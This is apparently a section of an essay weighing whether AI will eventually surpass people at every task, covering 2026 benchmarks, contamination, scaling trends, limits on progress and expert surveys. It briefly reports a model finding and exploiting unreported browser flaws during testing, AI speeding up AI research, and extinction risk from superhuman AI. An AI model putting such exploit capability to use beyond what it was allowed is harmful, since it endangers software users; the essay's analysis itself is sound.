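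A further experiment measured donations. After chatting with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Few of the effects on opinions and donations lasted. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect had vanished. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Hackenburg and colleagues add that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. All the persuaders were also strangers, so the experiment did not test the advantage that a friend or family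 doctor has.

### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Its hardest level, Tier 4, has 43 problems, two of them public, according to systems-analysis.ru. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 98%. The more exact figure is 97.6%, which fits 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reported that Astra had also solved the last problem in the tier that no model had solved before.

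These problems all have known answers, so for each one some mathematician has done at least as well as Astra. Problems that nobody has solved are a harder test. In August 2026, thezvi reported in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that an internal version of Astra had solved ten of them, and that finding the solutions took only about $2,000 of computation.

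One of the ten, Ehrhart's volume conjecture, is about how large a shape with no dents can be if its centre of gravity is at a point with whole-number coordinates and no other such point is inside it. In two dimensions, the largest possible area is 4.5, which is the area of the triangle with corners at (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Astra settled the question in every dimension.

OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company had tried other major problems without success and had not solved any of the Millennium Prize problems "yet". AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, and in November it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

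AI has solved some open problems that had defeated every mathematician who tried them, so on those problems it did better than the best mathematicians. This doesn't establish that AI is better at mathematics in general, because we seldom hear about the problems it tried and failed to solve. Fixing a list of problems in advance avoids this selection problem. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes such a list, made up of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. AI systems have to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, so their failures count as well.

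### Puzzles that people find easy

People often object that AI solves problems that are hard for people but struggles with ones that are easy for them. François Chollet designed the ARC tests to measure this weakness. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, uses unfamiliar games, and it revealed the weakness for only a few months. By autumn 2026, Astra needed about half as many actions per level as the human testers, on average, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

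ARC-AGI-3 sets a high human baseline. The Decoder explains that ten people tried each game for the first time and that the baseline is the second-best of them. The score squares the ratio of the baseline player's actions to the AI's, so an AI that needed 100 actions where that person needed 10 would get 1% for the level. Most people would not get full marks either. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which is what someone would get by using about 1.4 times as many actions as the baseline player on every level.

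The same page reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% with the official software and 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. So part of the gap between people and machines in early 2026 came from a test set-up that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and a person would also do badly under those conditions.

AI systems have also become much better at older puzzles of this kind. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Simple puzzles that the best models can't solve surely still exist, but designers have had trouble finding a whole class of them that stays unsolved for more than a year.

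### Software and long projects

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, tests whether the person in charge of a software project would accept an AI's changes, whereas earlier programming tests checked whether AI could fix a single fault. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in November, 49.1%, which means the person in charge would reject its work on about half of the tasks. To conclude that people are better, we would need to know how often the same person would accept a human programmer's first attempt.

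The same problem affects tests of office work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives three of Astra's scores but no human scores for comparison. Astra scored 72.6% on operating a computer (at about 40 minutes per task), 59.3% on realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on automating a procedure with many steps. The scores fall as the work requires a longer chain of decisions, though the tests also differ in other ways.

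Long projects are hard because uncorrected mistakes add up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it will finish a 10-step task about 90% of the time but a 200-step task only about 13% of the time. People make mistakes on more than one step in a hundred, but they usually notice and fix them. These figures would not apply to an agent that could do the same, so long projects largely test whether AI can catch its own errors.

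Learning on the job is another difficulty for AI systems, because employees have to use what they learned months earlier. The best agent on *Continual Learning Exam* completed fewer than a quarter of its series of linked assignments. Learning on the job currently seems to be people's clearest advantage over AI in desk work.

### Work with the hands

None of these tests required a machine to handle physical objects. A system can diagnose a rare disease from a written record without being able to draw blood. Moravec expected handling objects and moving through unfamiliar places to be among the last abilities machines would acquire, and people probably still outperform machines most at these tasks.

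Landgrebe and Smith think that this lead is permanent. They argue that people's practical skill operates below the level of consciousness, so no suitable training data could ever exist. Very little writing describes how hard to squeeze an egg, but a robot can measure its own grip and observe what happens to the egg, which is more or less how children learn. Engineers can also record skilled people's movements, or let robots practise in a simulation. Real-world data are slow and expensive to collect, because a robot can't speed up the fall of a cup, whereas a program can play thousands of games of chess in the time the cup takes to fall. This is a good reason to expect slow progress in robotics, but it gives little support to the claim that people's lead is permanent.

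### Contamination, faulty tests and Goodhart's law

Landgrebe and Smith also deny that high scores are good evidence of ability. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real bugs from public software projects. A system has to fix each bug, and the project's own tests check whether the fix works. Leading models were scoring nearly 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that people had checked, when OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting results on it.

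OpenAI found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. The bugs and their fixes were on the public internet, so they had ended up in the training data. Multiple-choice tests have the same problem. In one experiment, researchers hid a wrong option in each question and asked models to guess it, and some commercial models could. Knowing the subject would not reveal which wrong answer an examiner had made up, so the models had almost certainly seen the questions. A review of 55 studies concluded that no method of detecting such contamination is consistently reliable.

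The leading models initially scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that includes private software. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only some of the drop.

The second problem that OpenAI found has the opposite effect, making machines look worse than they are. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some of the tests rejected programs that worked. The share in the whole set must be lower, because OpenAI looked only where the model was failing. FrontierMath had similar trouble. Digital Applied (2026) reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of the roughly 350 problems and removed twelve, after which every model's score rose and their ranking stayed much the same. Errors in a benchmark are therefore as much a reason to doubt the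 failures it records as the successes.

Developers can also raise a score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If a company submits ten equally good versions, and chance typically shifts each rating up or down by 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 15 points too high. When researchers use one language model to grade another, the grader tends to rate longer answers and ones with citations higher, whether or not they are correct.

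Software written for a particular test can have an even larger effect. Given instructions that people had tailored to one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on one it had not seen. Most of the intelligence behind the first score came from the people who wrote the instructions.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that a flawed test of an ability doesn't show that the ability is absent, and that models have continued to improve, though more modestly, on tests that resist contamination.

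### Results that nobody could have memorised

One way to check for contamination is to compare a model's scores on problems its developer has seen and problems it hasn't. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4, along with their solutions. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back. In the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Neither difference was large enough to rule out chance, but memorised answers can't explain the model's success on the hidden Tier 4 problems.

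Open problems provide stronger evidence because a solution nobody has found isn't in any model's training data. Astra also wrote each of its ten proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A proof's fluency and length don't affect the result of the check, so it avoids the weaknesses of human judges and AI graders. People only have to check that the formal statement matches the original question. Security research has produced similar results. During testing, Astra found and exploited two flaws in V8, the engine that runs programs in Google's browser, before anyone had reported them to its maintainers.

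Landgrebe and Smith predicted in October 2026 that machines will fail if researchers test them on fresh material that nobody can optimise for, because machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". A token is a fragment of text that a language model reads or writes. Taken literally, the prediction was false when they made it. The proof of a new theorem is a token sequence that no training material contains, and so are the notes that Astra wrote on games that ARC Prize had kept private.

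Landgrebe and Smith could defend a narrower claim, that machines can handle new cases when the rules are fixed but not when the rules keep changing. This is the earlier worry about non-ergodic systems. Mathematics and ARC games follow fixed rules, and Landgrebe and Smith have always distinguished such systems from complex ones, like a society, whose rules change. ARC Prize likewise says that mastering its closed games does not prove that a system is an AGI.

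The persuasion experiments are some evidence against even the narrower version. Landgrebe and Smith argued in earlier work that AI cannot reproduce human dialogue, because every conversation creates its own context and the speakers' intentions keep shifting. Hackenburg and colleagues' systems held thousands of conversations with strangers who could say whatever they liked, and did better than people who talk for a living. But each conversation was short and had one fixed purpose. A better test of the narrower version would be a job that lasts for months while the employer, the customers and the goals all change, which is the kind of work current agents do worst.

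### Why no test can cover every task

Even many successes can't establish that machines can do every task, though one is enough to refute the claim that they can't do a particular task. The tasks in these studies are also an especially poor sample because researchers prefer tasks that are easy to score. Researchers can check a diagnosis against the patient's file, verify a proof by computer, and measure a change of opinion with a survey, but nobody has an answer key for raising a child or for running a village school well over ten years.

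If AI beat people at 300 tasks drawn at random from everything people do, we could be 95% confident that it would lose at no more than about 1% of tasks. (If it lost at more than that, the chance of 300 wins in a row would be less than 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.) But nobody has a complete list of tasks to draw from, and even this result would leave room for thousands of exceptions.

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues for a more fundamental limit. Majumdar defines a system as an AGI only in relation to a family of tasks, a probability for each task, a way of measuring performance and a budget of time and computing power. If any of these changes, a system that qualified may no longer do so. Even an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can disqualify it.

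Much of this effect comes from drawing a sharp line between passing and failing. If performance on each task is a number from 0 to 1, replacing 1% of the tasks can lower the average by at most 0.01. A system just above the line would fall below it while remaining almost exactly as useful. Failing after a tiny change to every task is more serious, as when an image classifier mistook an altered toy turtle for a rifle. Testers can look for such failures by varying their questions.

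Majumdar also proves that no computer program can correctly certify, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. The proof draws on a theorem by the mathematician Henry Rice about what programs do. A program could, for example, carry out a long calculation and then, if the calculation ever ends, behave like an AGI. Certifying that program would require knowing whether the calculation ends, and Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every calculation.

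The theorem has very few practical consequences. It also implies that no general method can tell whether a program adds two numbers correctly, yet engineers routinely prove this about particular programs. Testers can also set a time limit and fail any system that hasn't answered by then. The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from building an AGI, because a system can have abilities that no one can certify. But it does mean that a developer who announces an AGI will have to support the claim with a long record of varied work, as people do for claims about each other's abilities.

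## Trends in AI progress and what could stop it

Even if machines can surpass people at everything, they will do so only if people keep improving them for long enough. Writers who expect superhuman AI often take continued progress for granted. Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, sees "no sign of a slowdown in progress" and expects engineers to solve AI's lack of long-term memory eventually. We can't learn whether he is right by studying the brain, because progress depends on money, electricity, research and politics.

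### How people measure progress

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because the best models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score for each model, according to the website Globaia. It does this by estimating how hard each benchmark is along with how able each model is. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

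σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together, so it can compare two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they did take.

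The index's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, set at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning had gained about 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. This was at the top of the range expected from Epoch AI's trend line, which was based on models released up to June and gave about 168 for November, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. But the index has no score for human ability, so nobody can use the trend to predict when AI will surpass humans.

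METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, compares them with people more directly. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and for each task METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a task in minutes that takes a person two hours.

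The horizon was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reports that the horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. The latest figures are very uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of the hardest tasks and METR had too few harder ones to find its limit. In the task set that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

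Much of this progress came from using more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Even if sales stopped growing, total computing power would keep rising as long as companies bought more chips than they scrapped.

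### Why extending a line is risky

The trends in AI progress come from a period when developers' budgets and computing power were growing very fast, and that growth can't continue indefinitely. In *The State of the AI Market in Wartime*, the investor Shayne Heffernan (2026) writes that the four largest cloud companies have called for about $730 billion of capital spending in 2026. If they doubled that every year, they would spend about $93 trillion in 2033, most of what the world economy produces in a year today.

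Growth that will eventually level off can also look exponential until quite late. Suppose the time horizon follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve that levels off at 1,000 hours. At 12 hours it would be growing only 1.2% more slowly than a true exponential, which is too small a difference to detect in data as noisy as METR's. METR doesn't fit such a curve because it has seen no slowdown and small changes in the early data would greatly shift the predicted limit.

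Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results on four measures and checked how well each predicted the later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, and the best fit was two straight lines, with the steeper one for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves also fit well, so the data could not determine the rate of growth. These three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. Progress had not sped up on the fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts at writing a working program and no outside tools.

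METR's chart has drawn particular criticism. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low standard and that the chart covers only software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR tested a small and biased sample of people and that its tasks are unrealistic because they rarely involve scarce resources or costly mistakes and never involve other agents.

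Real work seems to be much harder for AI than benchmark tasks. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how staff at two AI companies use AI. It succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so AI would close the gap at OpenAI in less than two years if its performance on real work improved as fast as its benchmark results. But between June and October, the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly than the benchmark results.

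### Scaling laws

When developers train larger networks on more data, the networks' prediction error falls smoothly. Formulas that describe this are called scaling laws, and a common form is

L = L₀ + A·C^(−α),

where L is the error, C is the amount of computation used in training, and L₀ is the error that would remain however much computation developers used. Researchers find the constants A and α by experiment. If α is 0.05, using ten times as much computation removes about 11% of the avoidable error, and halving that error takes about a million times as much. So the laws themselves describe diminishing returns, and steady progress has required exponentially growing inputs.

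A scaling law predicts a model's error but not what the model will be able to do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the errors of the company's models as log-perplexity, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that a model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. It was about 0.99 (a typical p of 37%) for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and 0.91 (40%) for GPT-4, which could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. A model at about 0.76 (47%) began answering long-standing open questions in mathematics, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

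Such surprises happen partly because uncorrected mistakes add up over a long task. Raising an agent's reliability on each step from 99% to 99.9% raises its chance of finishing 200 steps from 13% to 82%, so a small, smooth improvement can look like a sudden new ability. The prediction error could also keep falling while some task stayed out of reach, since a model that predicts text slightly better won't necessarily be better at folding a shirt.

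The error also doesn't reflect anything developers do after pre-training. The blogger Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar errors, although they came almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came from later training and reasoning.

During those years many people declared that scaling was dead. GPT-4.5 disappointed its users in early 2025, and GPT-5 used less computation in pre-training than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gave two temporary causes, a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models. Earlier versions of GPT had each used about a hundred times as much computation as the one before. A hundredfold increase every two years requires a company's computing power to grow tenfold each year. At 2.5-fold a year, the same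 increase takes five years. Pre-training began to improve again in 2026. Developers had another method to turn to when one stalled, which is some evidence for premise 5 but doesn't guarantee that they always will.

### Power, chips, money and data

AI computing worldwide uses tens of gigawatts of electricity, comparable to New York State's use, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Heffernan lists memory chips, chip packaging, electrical transformers and grid connections among the current bottlenecks. Making the most advanced chips also depends on a few factories run by one Taiwanese company, TSMC.

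Money may run short sooner. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies would then have to use savings or raise money from investors, who could decide to stop providing it. An index of semiconductor shares fell by 12% on 5 November, partly over fears of limits on data centres (Heffernan, 2026, *The Week Ahead on Wall Street*).

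These shortages could slow progress for years but are unlikely to end it. People know how to build power stations and chip factories, and a stock market crash doesn't erase what researchers have learned. The internet kept growing after the crash of 2000, although many of the companies that built it went bankrupt.

Developers may also run out of good human writing to train models on. Reinforcement learning reduces this problem where a computer can check the answers, because the model learns from its own attempts. In a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined possible shortages of computing power, electricity and data up to 2030 and judged that developers could probably overcome each of them. Data will probably be hardest to get for work such as raising a child, where results take years to appear and people disagree about which results are good.

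### Will research get harder?

Research may slow down as people use up the easy ideas. Suppose the first advance takes a year and each one after it takes twice as much work as the one before. If the number of researchers stayed the same, ten advances would take 1,023 years. If the yearly amount of research also doubled after each advance, they would take only ten years. Machines that do research could provide that growth.

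AI may already be speeding up AI progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent more than two months examining Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. It saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in this.

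Outsiders can't check much of this. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR says it is sure that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain much of it.

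Another METR study found that AI agents reach diminishing returns sooner than people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. They had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% speedup cost them about $2,500 in labour. METR then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per attempt, and the best two achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. Even the most cost-effective model was better value than human labour only for budgets up to about $3,300. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since then, but the study shows why AI that speeds up easy research may speed up hard research less.

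### Catastrophes and deliberate limits

A catastrophe would end AI progress permanently only if it killed everyone or left the survivors unable ever to rebuild an industrial economy. A war that destroyed TSMC's factories would cause a long delay, but engineers elsewhere could eventually replace them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superhuman AI would cause human extinction, that catastrophe would not count against the prediction, because AI would already have surpassed people, at least in the abilities that mattered.

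People could also decide to stop AI progress. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Another Sanders bill, which would halt construction of AI data centres until Congress passed new rules, has not moved past committee, according to Heffernan. Local limits have had more success. New York enacted a pause in July, and on 3 November voters favoured restrictions in 40 of the 41 local data-centre measures decided.

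Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development but opposes a general pause. His November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes legislation with five parts, as Zvi notes in *AI #197*. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Even if they waited 90 days for each of ten generations in a row, the total delay would be about two and a half years. The plan is not law, although Anthropic has taken some steps towards it on its own.

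Pachocki's proposed limit could last longer. He wants developers to agree not to go below certain levels of prediction error until they can understand and monitor AI better. If they never learned to do that, and all kept the agreement, the limit would become permanent.

A ban would end progress only if it covered every country able to develop AI and lasted indefinitely, even as chips became cheaper and more people learned the methods. Lasting restraint is possible, since many countries ban human reproductive cloning and nobody is known to have cloned a person. But AI has far more military and commercial value than human cloning, which gives countries a stronger reason to keep developing it.

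### Why "eventually" needs less than "soon"

Suppose that each year there is a chance r that machines will surpass people at every task and a chance s that something will permanently stop progress. If neither happens, work continues the next year with the same chances. The probability of ever reaching the goal is then

r + (1 − r − s)r + (1 − r − s)²r + … = r/(r + s).

If r is 5% and s is 1%, this is about 83%. If both are 5%, it is 50%.

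| Yearly chance of success (r) | Yearly chance of a permanent stop (s) | Success within 10 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 38% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 5% | 38% | 83% |
| 5% | 5% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 5% | 8% | 17% | 17% |

The first two rows have the same final figure because it depends only on the ratio of r to s. Someone who expects AI to improve ten times more slowly than enthusiasts do can still agree with them about the eventual outcome, provided that a permanent stop is also ten times less likely each year. If progress slows but the yearly chance of a permanent stop stays the same, the final figure falls.

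A temporary pause would delay the date without changing the 83% probability, as long as nothing could permanently stop progress during the pause. If the 1% yearly risk continued through a 20-year pause, the probability would fall to about 68%. It could rise instead if people used the pause to make a catastrophe less likely.

### Does the yearly chance stay above zero?

The formula assumes that r is above zero and never changes. If some task is impossible for machines, r is zero and more time doesn't raise the chance of success. Someone who is 90% sure that no such task exists should multiply the 83% by 0.9, which gives 75%. Repeated failure should also lower that confidence. After 50 years of trying without success, it would fall from 90% to about 40%.

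Even a chance that never reaches zero may not be enough. Suppose that nothing can permanently stop progress, and that r starts at 5% but halves every year. The probability of ever succeeding is then only about 10%, because the later chances add little. If r instead falls to 5%/2 in the second year, 5%/3 in the third and so on, success is eventually certain, but its probability takes more than 500,000 years to reach one half. Premise 5 therefore requires both that nobody stops research and that research doesn't get harder too quickly.

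Recent progress is good evidence that r is not shrinking like this for most work people do on computers. It is weaker evidence about "every task", because in that case r depends on the hardest remaining task.

### Direction, speed and scale

Williams distinguishes AI's direction from the speed and scale of the change. People who expect superintelligence soon believe that AI will automate AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans, and that those systems will transform the world very soon after. Williams doubts the speed and scale, partly because such extraordinary changes are rare. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that AI will improve more slowly, have more uneven and less powerful abilities, and affect the world more gradually. He doesn't think they show that AI is heading in a different direction. He also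 rejects the idea that human abilities depend on mysterious mechanisms that machines could not in principle replicate.

The best-known version of this scepticism is a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argue that a new method has little effect until it becomes a useful product and people and organisations change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Safety rules slow adoption further in fields such as medicine.

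Most of this is about how quickly people will use AI, and a machine can outperform every doctor before hospitals adopt it. Slow adoption could still delay improvement, since developers learn from use and need the revenue. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that AI will not perform much better than trained people at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because people are already close to the limit. If they are right, premise 4 is nearly false for those tasks. AI systems have since out-persuaded elite debaters, but those experiments did not involve persuading people to act against their own interests.

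Someone can accept Williams's point about direction and still doubt that AI will surpass people at every task. AI could keep improving at nursing forever and never become as good as the best nurse, if its improvements shrank quickly enough. Williams treats whether AI's abilities remain uneven as a question of scale, but it can determine whether AI surpasses people at every task.

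## Expert surveys and the record of past forecasts

Nobody can measure the chance that AI will eventually surpass people at every task, so researchers have asked experts to estimate it. In most surveys, experts estimate when machines will reach some level of ability, not whether they ever will. Their answers also depend heavily on how the question describes "everything".

### The AI Impacts surveys

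The research group AI Impacts ran the best-known surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first, which drew replies from 352 researchers. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote that October to everyone it could reach who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered them $50 each. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,778 people took part, 15% of those contacted. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon". The latest published answers therefore predate the first reasoning models.

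The surveys asked about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines working without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both questions, respondents were asked to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

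Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the number of years until the chance of HLMI reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

| Survey | Researchers | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
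| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

### Why "every task" came 69 years before "every occupation"

An occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, they can presumably do every occupation too, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Yet in 2023 the experts put FAOL 69 years after HLMI, and the gap was also more than 60 years in the other two surveys. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the gap.

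In a preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say that they do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. Some may also have estimated, despite the instructions, when employers would adopt the machines. Respondents also reached the FAOL question only after estimating when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then naming an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

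Having respondents first name the hardest occupation to automate probably matters a good deal, because someone asked only about "every task" may think of typical tasks. The date at which machines can do everything depends only on the hardest case, so respondents who have that case in mind are answering the question more carefully.

Other answers from 2023 support this explanation. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics only by 2050. The dates for surgery and AI research were later still. All of these are tasks or consist of tasks, so the forecasts contradict one another, and the 2047 date is better read as a guess about *most* tasks.

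*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports an earlier survey, which directly asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks machines could take over. The median answers were about a fifth already, an even chance of 90% in 25 years, and an even chance of 99% in 50 years. The respondents thus expected the step from 90% to 99% to take as long as the step from a fifth to 90%, and the 99% forecast doesn't cover the last 1% of tasks.

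Readers mostly hear about the earlier date, the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at 20 publications that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or full automation of labor (FAOL), and six of those gave only HLMI. Adamczewski prefers to combine the answers to the two questions, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

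Even the form of the question makes a large difference. People asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away. When people were instead asked how likely HLMI was by particular years, their answers reached 50% at 34 years.

### How many experts think it will never happen?

AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance that machines can do everything to reach 90%, taking for granted that it would. It did not ask anyone for the chance that machines will *ever* do everything. Some respondents wrote "never" anyway. AI Impacts recorded these answers as 100 million years and did not publish a count, but a single such answer raises the average so much that we can estimate how many there were.

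According to Adamczewski, the average answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years. About 875 people answered this form of the question, and four answers of "never" would produce exactly that average:

4 × 100,000,000 / 875 ≈ 457,000.

The average time given for a 50% chance was only 1,310 years, so apparently nobody answered "never". For full automation of labor (FAOL), the averages imply that about 1% of respondents thought the chance would never reach 90%, and slightly fewer thought it would never reach 50%.

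The other half of the respondents sounded much more doubtful. Their median estimate of the chance of FAOL within 50 years was 10%, and at least 15% said zero. Those who said zero may still expect FAOL eventually, but the fitted curves suggest that some of them expect an extremely long wait. For 2100, Adamczewski finds one large group with a probability near zero and another with a probability near one. The average probability of FAOL does not reach 80% until 2843. The disagreement is real, but the 2843 date depends on the shape of the curves, because nobody was asked about that year.

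The HLMI question assumes that science continues undisturbed, and so assumes part of premise 5, that progress continues long enough. The answers are therefore mainly about whether machines *can* do everything. If AI researchers knew of a special feature of the brain that machines could not match, we would expect more of them to write "never". Their answers are only modest evidence for premise 2, because knowing how to train neural networks does not make someone an expert on what brains can do.

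### A panel that asked about this century

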